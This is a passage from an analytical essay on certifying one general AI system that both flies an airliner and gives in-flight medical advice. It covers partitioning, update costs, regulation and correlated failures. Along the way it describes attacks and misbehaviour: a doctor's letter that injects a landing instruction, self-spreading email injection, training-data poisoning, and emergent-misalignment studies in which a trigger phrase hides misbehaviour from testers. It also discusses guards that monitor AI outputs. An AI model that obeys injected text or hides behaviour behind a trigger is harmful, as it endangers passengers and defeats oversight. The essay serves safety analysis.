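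Suppose design reviews leave an assessor 99% sure that a flight program contains no fault that could cause a crash, and the program then flies for 100 million hours without such a failure. For the remaining 1%, the assessor assumes the worst case, in which a fault is rare enough to have caused no failure in those hours but common enough to cause one soon afterwards. The chance of a crash-causing failure in the next billion hours is then about 0.7%. Without the reviews, an assessor using the 3/n rule could not rule out as many as 30 such failures in those billion hours.

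The assessor had already put the risk at no more than 1% before the program flew, so nearly all the confidence came from the reviews rather than the flying. An AI maker would therefore need something equivalent to those reviews. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make near-complete understanding of a critical component's behaviour the central requirement, and they consider this infeasible for machine learning. Nobody can read a billion learned parameters the way engineers read an autopilot's code, line by line, and conclude that they contain no fatal fault.

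This counts against a specialist neural network as well as a generalist one, but the specialist's maker can at least list the hazards of its one job. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the developer of a base model can hardly begin this early work, because the developer doesn't know the environments in which the model will run. The companies that build products on the model have to do it instead.

### How one update reopens every approval

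AI developers revise their models often, and a combined system makes each revision more expensive to approve. Suppose an airline has one system that flies aircraft, treats ill passengers and uses engine data to judge whether an aircraft is fit to depart. Each job has its own approval and needs two improvements a year. Three separate products would need six updates and six reassessments a year.

In the combined system, all three jobs use the same parameters, so an update that improves the medical advice may change how the system flies. If each of the six updates reopens all three approvals, the system needs 18 reassessments a year. More generally, with k jobs that each need u updates, separate products require k × u reassessments and the combined system requires k² × u. Ten jobs with two updates each would require 200 reassessments instead of 20.

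How much work each reassessment takes is debatable. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that changing a single line of code, or one parameter of a neural network, invalidates every claim based on past safe hours. He cites an outage in July 2019, when one bad firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web. If regulators took this literally, the flying system would have to restart its testing after every medical update.

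In conventional software, engineers can often limit retesting by tracing which parts of a program a change can affect. If a new passenger menu can't affect the flight controls, they don't have to repeat the flight tests. When a single AI handles both jobs and a change alters the parameters they share, engineers can't rule out an effect on flying this way, so they have to run new tests to show that it hasn't got worse.

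The airline could release its changes together once a year, which cuts the 18 reassessments to three, but a known flaw in the medical advice might then remain uncorrected for eleven months. The airline could also freeze a version for each job, so that flying stays on version 4 while medicine moves to version 6. This avoids the needless reassessments, but the airline then has several models developed from the same original instead of a single system.

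A third method keeps the base model fixed and trains a small set of extra parameters for each job. A medical update then doesn't affect flying, as long as the flying instance never loads the medical parameters. The airline again has separate products built on one base model, and it still has to reopen all three approvals whenever it replaces that model.

### Dobbe and the curse of flexibility

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws a stronger conclusion, that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Dobbe bases this on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who describes a "curse of flexibility" in software.

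Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so its designers can keep adding functions until they can no longer understand what they have built. When something goes wrong, they are tempted to add a patch rather than revisit the design. According to Leveson, the worst problems arise when no one involved knows which behaviour to require of the software and which to forbid. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case because their makers intend them for countless uses and cannot explain their inner workings. He adds that when other companies build products on such a model, the model's programmers are even further from the doctors or pilots who know the work.

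Dobbe's complaint about hidden workings applies to specialist neural networks too, since a model can do a single job, as AlphaFold does, and still be impossible to interpret. His other complaint, that nobody can say what a general-purpose system should and should not do, is about breadth. A maker that can't state the right behaviour can't write a safety case for the system, however many tests it passes.

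However, Dobbe also insists that safety belongs to the whole system, including its users and procedures, and that no model can be safe in isolation. He argues that a safe system can contain unreliable parts. For example, forecasts from AI weather models are sometimes wrong, but aviation can usually tolerate this because crews update them with live measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. A general model can likewise be part of a safe system, provided that the rest of the system keeps the model's mistakes from causing harm.

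Dobbe allows for something like this when he writes that, if a model will sometimes produce unsafe outputs, engineers should either stop those outputs from leading to harm or reconsider using the model. He still thinks simpler models would make more sense for many high-stakes uses, because engineers can analyse them. So his argument is strong against releasing a general model to do whatever people ask in a cockpit or a clinic, but much weaker against a product that uses the same model for one stated job, inside limits that other parts of the system enforce.

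### What a bound must guarantee

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend enforcing such limits with a guard, a simpler component that checks the AI's behaviour while it runs. A guard is useful when an answer is hard to produce but easier to check. On the airliner, a guard might hold a table of maximum doses and unlock the medicine cabinet only for a drug and dose that the table allows.

For this to work, every dangerous output has to pass through the guard. If the AI can also persuade the crew to use tablets from another passenger's handbag, the lock does very little. The guard also needs its own information. If it takes the patient's weight and allergies from the AI's summary of the conversation, a mistake in the summary will affect both the AI and the guard. The guard also needs partitioning, which is isolation that stops a fault in one function from disturbing another on the same equipment.

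The guard's makers must also be able to verify it far more thoroughly than they can verify the AI. Suppose the AI recommends a dangerous dose in one case in 1,000, and the airline wants no more than one in 100,000 to reach a patient. The guard may then miss at most one dangerous dose in 100. To demonstrate this on the AI's own mistakes, testers need to collect 300 of them and see the guard catch every one. At one mistake per 1,000 cases, that takes about 300,000 cases. Testing the AI and the guard as a single unit would take just as many.

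The guard saves work only because it is simple. Testers can feed it millions of test doses in an afternoon, or prove from its few rules that it never accepts a dose above the limit. A second large model acting as the guard would offer neither advantage. McDermid and colleagues also warn that when one AI guards another, both may fail in the same way unless they differ in design and training data.

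The guard must also detect when a case falls outside the operating domain. A table of adult doses is dangerous for a nine-year-old, so the guard must obtain the patient's age and must not apply the table to a child.

Finally, the system needs a safe fallback for when the guard blocks an action. If an AI pilot commands a steep dive, the guard can pass control to a conventional autopilot that holds the aircraft level while a better plan is found on the ground. But if the guard rejects a heart drug, the passenger still has chest pain and may die without treatment.

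Another reason medicine is harder to bound is that most of the severe errors in the NOHARM results were omissions, and a guard that inspects doses will not detect that the AI never asked about blood thinners. Designers could require the crew to answer a fixed list of questions before the system gives any drug advice, but this only covers omissions that somebody anticipated.

Flying has a further advantage because a few measurements, such as speed, height and bank angle, largely describe a safe state. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that one can monitor health similarly, through temperature, breathing and heart rate. But by the time these show that a drug was wrong, the patient has already taken it. A combined system would therefore need at least two quite different bounds, and the case for the medical one would probably be weaker.

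### What American and European regulators require

In the United States, separate agencies would judge the two halves of the combined system. The FDA would review the medical function for its intended use. Under its 2020 policy for products with several functions, the FDA does not review the non-medical functions themselves, but it considers whether they could make the medical function less safe or effective. The maker would therefore have to explain to the FDA why flying the aircraft cannot make the system's advice about chest pain worse.

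The FDA can also reduce the burden of updates by authorising a plan for future changes together with the device, which US law has allowed since 2022. In guidance completed in December 2024, the agency asks makers to describe the changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the benefits and risks. A maker that follows its plan needs no new application for each change. But the changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a maker could plan to retrain a system on new heart tracings, but not to have a system that only reads tracings start prescribing treatment. The FDA's authorisation of a medical update also wouldn't bind the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which would still have to consider how the update affects the system's flying.

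Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Approval of an AI pilot for one type of aircraft would therefore not extend to another type, let alone to work in a clinic.

Aviation regulators are still working out how to treat systems that learn. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and it favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works alongside one, and at Level 3 it acts largely on its own. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only Level 1 and Level 2 systems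 whose models stay fixed in service. An airliner with no pilot would be at Level 3, so this guidance would not cover it. In late 2025 EASA made its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and their uses separately. A company that supplies a general-purpose model must document it, give information to those who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the supplier must also test for and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. None of these duties requires the supplier to show that the model is safe for a particular job, such as treating chest pain.

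That obligation falls on the provider of a high-risk system, broadly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight, achieve appropriate accuracy and complete a conformity assessment before sale. A substantial change requires a new assessment. As with the FDA's plans, a system that keeps learning is exempt from this for changes that the provider set out in advance and the first assessment covered.

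These high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The list of uses includes emergency patient triage, while medical devices that need an outside assessor come under the product rules. The developer of a system that judged how urgent the passenger's condition was and chose his treatment might therefore have to consider both dates. Medical device law applies to the system in the meantime.

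The Act mostly does not apply directly to civil aviation, but EU lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules. In Europe, too, the combined system would have to satisfy two bodies of law, even though both functions would be in one product.

The Act also determines who is responsible when a system's purpose changes. Suppose an airline buys a general chatbot to answer questions about meals and connecting flights, then instructs it to recommend drugs to sick passengers. If that makes it a high-risk system, the airline becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must still cooperate and supply the necessary information unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

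### The eye surgeon and the general practitioner

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that, after heavy lobbying by the makers of large models, the AI Act restricts some specialised models more than models said to have general abilities. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on eyes.

An imaginary company sells an AI for planning eye operations. The product is a medical device that will almost certainly need an outside assessor, so the company must meet the full set of high-risk duties from August 2028. The supplier of a general-purpose model must provide documentation, have a copyright policy and meet the other duties described above, even though surgeons could use its model to plan the same operation. The complaint looks right on a simple comparison of these two companies.

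But if anyone sells the general model as a planner of eye operations, that product is also a medical device, and its provider has the same high-risk duties as the specialist company. Under the Act, these duties depend on what the product is for, even if it is built on a general model. In the analogy, the general practitioner needs the same permission as the ophthalmologist before operating. The analogy also confuses a model with a system, because the general model's supplier is more like a medical school than like either doctor.

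The complaint is stronger when nobody declares a medical purpose. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can state that its chatbot is not for medical use, but a patient can still ask it about his eye. The patient has no duties under the Act, which exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The chatbot may then give the same advice as the specialist product without having passed the same assessment. A company that claims skill in one field faces more scrutiny than one that disclaims every field but still answers questions about them, so companies have a reason to be vague about what their systems are for.

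A supplier that rules out high-risk uses can also avoid the duty to help whoever later adapts its system for such a use. The adapter then has to prove that the product is safe, while much of the relevant knowledge stays with the supplier. Agreements between the two companies can provide for sharing some of that knowledge, and the Act still separately requires suppliers of general-purpose models to inform those who build on them. But neither gives the adapter the near-complete understanding of a critical component that Bloomfield and Rushby require.

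This Act's timetable currently favours the specialist. Duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while the eye-surgery company has almost two more years before its high-risk duties begin. The company must already comply with medical device law, as would anyone who sold the general model for the same operation.

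## How one job can interfere with another inside a shared system

The maker of a system that both flies an aircraft and gives medical advice would have to explain to the FDA why the flying can't make the advice worse. Aircraft makers have faced a similar problem with conventional software since the 1990s, when they began running several functions on one computer.

### From one computer per function to shared computers

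On older airliners, the autopilot, the autothrottle (which sets engine power) and the flight management system each had its own computers. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) explains that a fault in one function rarely spread to another because the functions shared almost nothing. They exchanged some data, but designers could make each function tolerate bad data from the others.

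This arrangement was expensive. A large airliner could carry up to 50 processors for its major functions, and each took up space, drew power and needed cooling and maintenance. A single failed processor could still ground the aircraft because the others couldn't take over its work.

Integrated modular avionics puts many functions on a few shared computers. According to Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007), Boeing said this took 2,000 pounds off the 787's electronics compared with similar earlier aircraft, and Airbus said it halved the number of different processor units on the A380. The 787's central system also replaced more than 100 separate boxes, and GE, which supplies it, says the system runs 80 applications from more than 60 vendors. All these figures come from the manufacturers.

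Sharing also gives faults new ways to spread. According to Rushby, the Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost when keyboard input overflowed its allotted memory and overwrote part of a critical flight control function. On the Clementine spacecraft, a software fault sent garbage over a shared data line, and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

If any program can damage any other, engineers have to check all of them as strictly as the most critical one. Cabin light software would need the same scrutiny as the flight controls. Partitioning removes this burden if it works. Rushby's test is that a shared computer must stop faults from spreading as well as separate computers would. For functions that don't exchange data, he gives a simpler test, that software in one partition must behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does. Engineers can then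 test a function with the other partitions empty and expect the same results when those partitions are full.

### How a partition works

ARINC 653 is a standard for operating systems that divide a computer in this way. Before the flight, engineers give each function its own region of memory. While the software runs, hardware called the memory management unit checks every address a program tries to use. If the cabin-lighting program tries to write into the flight controls' region, the hardware blocks it and hands control to the kernel, the small core of the operating system and the only software that can change the boundaries.

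The kernel also divides processor time. It might give flight control 20 milliseconds in every 100, then give the next function its own slot. It sets a timer before handing over the processor and takes the processor back when the timer expires, whether or not the program has finished. It then saves that program's working values and loads those of the next. A program stuck in a loop wastes only its own slot. However, a slot may go unused when its function has nothing to do.

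Functions exchange data only through channels that engineers have set up in advance. The receiving function must allow for the sender putting arbitrary data in the channel at any moment.

All of this depends on the kernel, so engineers must check it at least as strictly as the most critical function it protects. Complying with the standard doesn't prove that the partitioning is good. Rapita Systems quotes a warning about this from the standard, which defines what partitioning should do but doesn't explain how to build it properly.

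Chips with several processor cores make it harder to divide time between functions. Two functions can run on different cores at once, never touch each other's data, and still slow each other down because they use the same route to memory. *The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs* (Carletti, Brilli and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of this effect on commercial chips. On one of them, a program took up to 12 times as long when three other cores wrote to memory continuously. Adding traffic from the chip's accelerator could push the slowdown above 60 times. The kind of test earlier researchers treated as the worst case would have shown a slowdown of only 1.3 times.

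One core may interfere even with another core's private memory. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) models a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core computer. Each core has its own small store of recently used data, but everything in it must also be in a larger store that all the cores share. When one core's data pushes another's out of the shared store, the private copy is removed too, and the second core has to fetch the data again.

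The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) asks makers to find every channel through which programs could interfere with each other and to verify their protection against each one. It leaves out simultaneous multithreading, a common technique for running several programs on one core, because neither the industry nor regulators know enough about it. It also generally assumes that programs stay on the cores assigned to them at start-up. Airliners have used shared computers for about thirty years, but engineers still can't share every part of a modern chip with confidence.

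### What corresponds to a partition in a neural network

A standard neural network has no equivalent of the memory management unit. Every input, whether an altitude or a pulse, passes through the same parameters, and none are reserved for flying. If one program contains the whole network, both jobs are in the same partition, however well the computer separates its partitions.

Some large models look more promising for keeping jobs separate because they use a "mixture of experts", in which certain layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. For each small piece of text, a learned component called a router selects a few experts and skips the rest. An expert does not necessarily correspond to a subject such as medicine or aviation.

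The experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't usually specialise by subject. In a January 2024 paper on Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, researchers at the French company Mistral looked for such specialisation and found no obvious pattern. The router, which chooses the experts for each piece of text, seemed to respond more to the text's form than to its topic. The experts also share the router and the rest of the network, including the parts that relate one word to another. An update meant for medical work can therefore change which experts the model uses for flying.

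Routing can also let one user's request affect another's. Some designs limit how much text each expert can process at once, so a request may lose its place with an expert to other requests processed at the same time. In a small-scale demonstration, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona changed a model's answer to one query by sending other queries alongside it (*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, 2024). This resembles the contention between processor cores, except that it can change the answer as well as delay it.

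Designers could fully separate the jobs by giving each its own parameters and using a fixed switch to choose between them, but the system would then contain a separate model for each job.

### When training for one job changes another

The best-known kind of interference is forgetting, in which a network loses the ability to do an old job as it learns a new one. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly forgot the first.

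An invented example shows why this can happen even when the network has room for both jobs. A tiny model has two parameters, a and b, and computes its output as

a × x + b × y

In the only flying case, x and y are both 1 and the correct output is 2. The model has learned a = 1 and b = 1, so its flying output is correct. In the only medical case, x is 1, y is 0 and the correct output is 3. Training on this case alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, since b has no effect when y is 0. The medical output is now correct, but the flying output is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

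A model with a = 3 and b = −1 would get both cases right. Training would have produced these values if it had included the flying case, which is why developers often mix old examples into new training. But this protects only the behaviour those examples cover. If they include no landing with a failed engine, a medical update could make the model worse at that landing without affecting any other.

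Forgetting can also weaken safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on ordinary, harmless instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 somewhat more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers recommended harming people or said that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

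The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model didn't become misaligned. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote it. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the question, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

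Others soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models from three families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. Researchers at OpenAI also found the effect in a reasoning model, and reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse it. In *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o but now also old.

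The medical version of the experiment is the most relevant to the airliner, but it used deliberately bad advice. A careful maker wouldn't do that, and an occasional error in a medical dataset might not have the same effect. The experiments also measured what models said in conversation, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model would make mistakes in flying. They do show that engineers can't tell from an update's subject which jobs it will affect, so the maker of a combined system has to reassess its flying after a medical update.

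### When one job's information enters another

Interference can also occur without training. A language model processes its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents as one sequence, called its context. If one instance does both jobs, the flight data and the passenger's symptoms are both in its context.

Some of the resulting mistakes would be accidental. A flight attendant might type "pressure falling fast" about the passenger's blood pressure, and the system might take it as a report about cabin pressure, which would require an immediate descent. Irrelevant material can also make a model's reasoning worse. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the language models of the time solved far fewer of them. Newer models are better at arithmetic, but an airline would want evidence that they can ignore an hour of medical conversation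 during a difficult landing.

Someone could also cause mistakes deliberately. Suppose the passenger hands over a letter from his doctor that includes an instruction for the system to land at a particular airport. The network has no firm boundary between text to obey and text to read only as information. Developers train models to distinguish the two, but this learned distinction may fail when the wording is unfamiliar. Bloomfield and Rushby say that safeguarding an AI model by adjusting the model itself is like having a fox guard a henhouse.

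El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention a similar attack on email. If a language model's output goes straight into replies, an attacker can send a message that makes the model copy the attack into those replies, infecting the recipients' systems. On the airliner, the equivalent mistake would be to let text written for the medical job reach the flight controls.

### When both jobs need the system at once

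An ill passenger and a failing engine may need attention in the same minute, and people handle such competing demands badly. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so occupied with a faulty indicator light that they didn't notice the aircraft descending, and about 100 people died in the crash.

A shared computer can miss a deadline simply because it is busy with another job. In a made-up example, the flying job needs 40 milliseconds of computing in every 100, and one medical answer needs 3 seconds. If the system finishes the medical answer before it returns to flying, it misses 30 flying deadlines in a row. If it instead gives the medical job a fixed slot of 50 milliseconds in every 100, the answer takes 6 seconds and the system meets every flying deadline.

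Giving each job its own core would avoid the wait, but contention for memory could still delay the flying job. If the medical job's use of memory made the flying job run three times slower, 40 milliseconds of work would take 120, and it would miss every deadline. Carletti and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns.

Even if flying can interrupt every other job, an urgent flying task can still run late. It may need something that a low-priority task is using, while a medium-priority task keeps the low-priority one from finishing. Rushby notes that this problem caused communications between NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander and its rover to break down in 1997, even though engineers already knew a remedy and the lander's operating system offered it.

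A language model produces its output one piece at a time, so an instance that is halfway through telling the crew how to give aspirin can't issue a flight command at the same time. Designers could interrupt the answer, but they would have to make sure the crew don't act on half of it.

### El-Mhamdi and colleagues on security

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that general systems are also easier to attack, partly because of their size. Training combines many proposed changes to the parameters, and an attacker who can insert examples into the data can influence some of those changes. The usual defence is to discard changes that are unusually far from the average, but this works less well in a large model because legitimate changes also vary widely.

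Suppose a model has d parameters, and genuine changes to each of them vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A genuine change to the whole model then lies about √d from the average. An attacker can make false changes that lie at the same distance, so they don't look unusual, but all point in one direction. If 1% of the changes are false, they move the average by about 0.01 × √d. This is 0.1 for a model with 100 parameters, which hardly matters, but 10 for a model with a million. More sophisticated filters reduce the damage but need more computation.

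El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue mainly against large models, and a large model may do only one job. Under their definition, even a system with trillions of parameters is specialised if outsiders can ask it for only a few services. Their point about varied data applies more directly to systems that do many jobs. A false record is easier to find among heart tracings than in a huge collection of web text. They also point out that a model that accepts longer inputs gives attackers more room to write instructions that get round its safeguards.

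The strongest argument for using separate AI systems to fly an airliner and treat a sick passenger is the principle of least privilege, which says that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. The medical system has to read the heart monitor and ask for the medicine cabinet to be unlocked, but it never needs the flight controls. An attacker who takes it over can therefore endanger the passenger but not the aircraft. A single instance that does both jobs can't follow this principle, because it has to keep flying the aircraft while it treats the passenger. Anyone who can send it a message about chest pain is then communicating with a system that also controls the aircraft.

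A part with limited access can still do harm, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a medical system with no access to anything can still persuade the crew to give the wrong drug, so other parts of the system must check its recommendations.

They also argue that engineers can test specialised parts separately. Their example is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. It does one precisely defined thing, which has helped researchers study it thoroughly, and much other software now uses it. But in aviation, regulators still have to judge the whole aircraft, as Rushby noted in *Modular Certification* (2001).

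### Which remedies close which routes

Designers have several ways to separate two jobs that use the same base model.

Operators can run a separate instance for each job. The instance that flies the aircraft then never sees a doctor's letter meant for the medical instance, as long as the two don't share stored memory or exchange unrestricted text. But if both instances load the same parameters, updating those parameters for medical work still changes both.

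Freezing a version for each job stops interference from training, but it doesn't affect what a running instance reads or how long it waits for the processor.

Adapters, the small sets of extra parameters that a maker can train for each job, achieve much the same with less duplication. In a common method called LoRA, a layer's large table of parameters W stays fixed, and training adjusts two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

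W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter for it might hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Small adapters can still have broad effects. Turner and colleagues caused emergent misalignment with a single adapter of the smallest possible kind. The maker must therefore keep the two jobs' adapters separate, even if merging them would save memory.

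Restricting tools and permissions limits the harm from interference but doesn't prevent it. Even if the medical instance becomes confused or an attacker takes control of it, it can't command a descent. None of these measures ensures that flying gets enough computing time, so the designers also have to reserve processors or time slots for it.

| Remedy | Interference from training | Interference through shared context | Competition for computing time |
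|---|---|---|---|
| Separate instances | Remains | Stops, if they share no memory and exchange only checked messages | Remains |
| A frozen version for each job | Stops | Remains | Remains |
| An adapter for each job on a fixed base model | Stops, if neither job loads the other's adapter | Remains | Remains |
| Restricted tools and permissions | Remains, with less harm | Remains, with less harm | Remains |
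| Reserved processors or time slots | Remains | Remains | Stops, if the jobs also can't slow each other's access to memory |

An airline could prevent all three kinds of interference by running separate instances, each with its own adapters, permissions and processors. It would then have two specialist systems built on one base model, and a flaw in that model could still affect both.

Separating closely linked jobs has its own dangers, as Rushby argues with the example of the autopilot and the autothrottle. The autopilot controlled the angle of the aircraft's nose and the autothrottle controlled engine power, but each affects both speed and height. The two functions kept disturbing each other, especially in turbulence. Engineers added special modes to cope, but these confused pilots. Rushby links such confusion to numerous fatal crashes and regards shared computers as the best hope of designing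 such functions together.

Nose angle and engine power need continuous coordination, but flying and medicine are linked much more loosely. They mainly affect each other in the decision to divert, for which a few short messages would be enough. The medical system might send "needs a hospital within 90 minutes", for example. Rushby describes a proposal by the engineer Hermann Kopetz that would make such messages safer. The sender states how long its information will remain accurate, since it has more information than the receiver about how quickly things may change. The medical system could add that its estimate holds for ten minutes, and send a new one before then.

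## When one fault reaches every job at once

A flaw in a shared base model could make both the flying system and the medical system fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which means that several systems fail from one shared cause. McDermid and colleagues give a flood and a loss of cooling as examples of such causes. They call it a common-mode failure when systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software.

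### The beta-factor model

Suppose a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug once in 1,000 cases, and a pharmacist who checks every prescription misses one in every 1,000 dangerous ones. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same case with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million.

But both may use the same drug guide, and the guide may contain a misprint. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for this. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, engineers attribute a share β of each component's failures to common causes and the remaining 1 − β to the component itself. If each fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

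βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about once in 10,000 cases. The doctor and the pharmacist are each as reliable as before, but dangerous prescriptions now get past both a hundred times as often.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the first term, so if the hospital halved both error rates, the joint rate would only halve. With independent failures, it would fall to a quarter. A second pharmacist would hardly help, because the model assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail, as PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* points out. That assumption is too pessimistic if the second pharmacist uses a different guide, and engineers have more detailed models for causes that affect only some of the group.

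### Total errors and shared errors

Suppose a hospital wants AI to do both jobs. It can buy two separate systems that each fail in 0.2% of cases, with β = 0.1, or buy one system that fails in only 0.1% of cases and use it in both roles. The table shows what happens in 100,000 cases if the shared system makes the same errors in both roles.

| | Two separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
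| Errors as prescriber | 200 | 100 |
| Errors as checker | 200 | 100 |
| Total errors | 400 | 200 |
| Cases in which both roles fail | about 20 | 100 |

The shared system makes half as many errors, but five times as many dangerous prescriptions reach a patient.

The total matters more when the jobs are unrelated. A wrong dose on one flight and a bad landing on another harm different people, and doing either job correctly could not have prevented the error in the other. The shared system is then the better choice on these numbers. Mistakes about a heart tracing and a runway are also unlikely to coincide unless the whole system stops working.

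Shared errors matter more when one job is to catch mistakes made in the other. The shared system would then be safer only if, as checker, it missed fewer than about 20% of the errors it made as prescriber. That would be hard to achieve because the model has the same training and the same patient record in both roles.

### Jobs that check each other

Organisations often separate two jobs for this reason, even when one person could do both well. A doctor may know as much about drugs as the pharmacist, but if she checks her own prescriptions, she may repeat the reasoning that led to a mistake.

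Flying and medical systems seldom check each other's work, so combining them removes little protection of this kind. Combining jobs would remove more if the airline's AI also used engine data to judge whether an aircraft was fit to depart. If it had wrongly learned that a certain vibration was harmless, it would clear the aircraft for departure and then disregard the vibration in the air. A separate inspection system might have kept the aircraft on the ground. The airline could test the combined system at both jobs, find it better than any rival at each, and not notice that the airline had lost a check.

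A check, like a guard, needs a safe fallback, which it uses when the two systems disagree. In the 1980s, Swedish railways ran two separately written signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs' results differed. A hospital has no equivalent of a red signal, so it would need a person to settle disagreements quickly.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of whether separately made systems fail independently was done with human programmers. In a method called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method depends on the versions rarely failing on the same input.

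Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million test cases.

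Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst still got 99% of the cases right. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities often failed on the same cases, so where the students studied did not explain the overlap. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. For example, four programmers assumed that they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

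Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggested that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one program and leave the ones that several share. If so, more testing would lower p but raise β, and engineers who assumed β stayed the same would overestimate the benefit of a second system. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They had tested a single small program and warned that the result might not extend to others.

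Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five AI programming tools, using 23 models and three programming languages in 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected from independent failures. Many had made the same geometry mistake. They computed the circle through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

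Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the benefit came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. That program failed 10,469 times on its own, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs from twelve models for 224 problems to measure how much of its possible benefit voting delivers. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time on average, and a group of five solved it 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same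 model, the share fell to 24%.

They also found that changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference to how far failures overlapped. They didn't try telling a model to act as a sceptical reviewer, but the result gives little reason to expect that new instructions would turn a prescriber into an independent checker. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as values at the limits of what the problem allowed. In a hospital, these would be like the unusual patients for whom a second opinion is most valuable.

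### Correlated errors in language models

When two medical systems are both wrong, the greater danger is that they give the same wrong answer, because then no disagreement prompts anyone to investigate. If the prescriber recommends ten times the right dose and the checker would have wrongly chosen another drug, that difference can reveal the problem.

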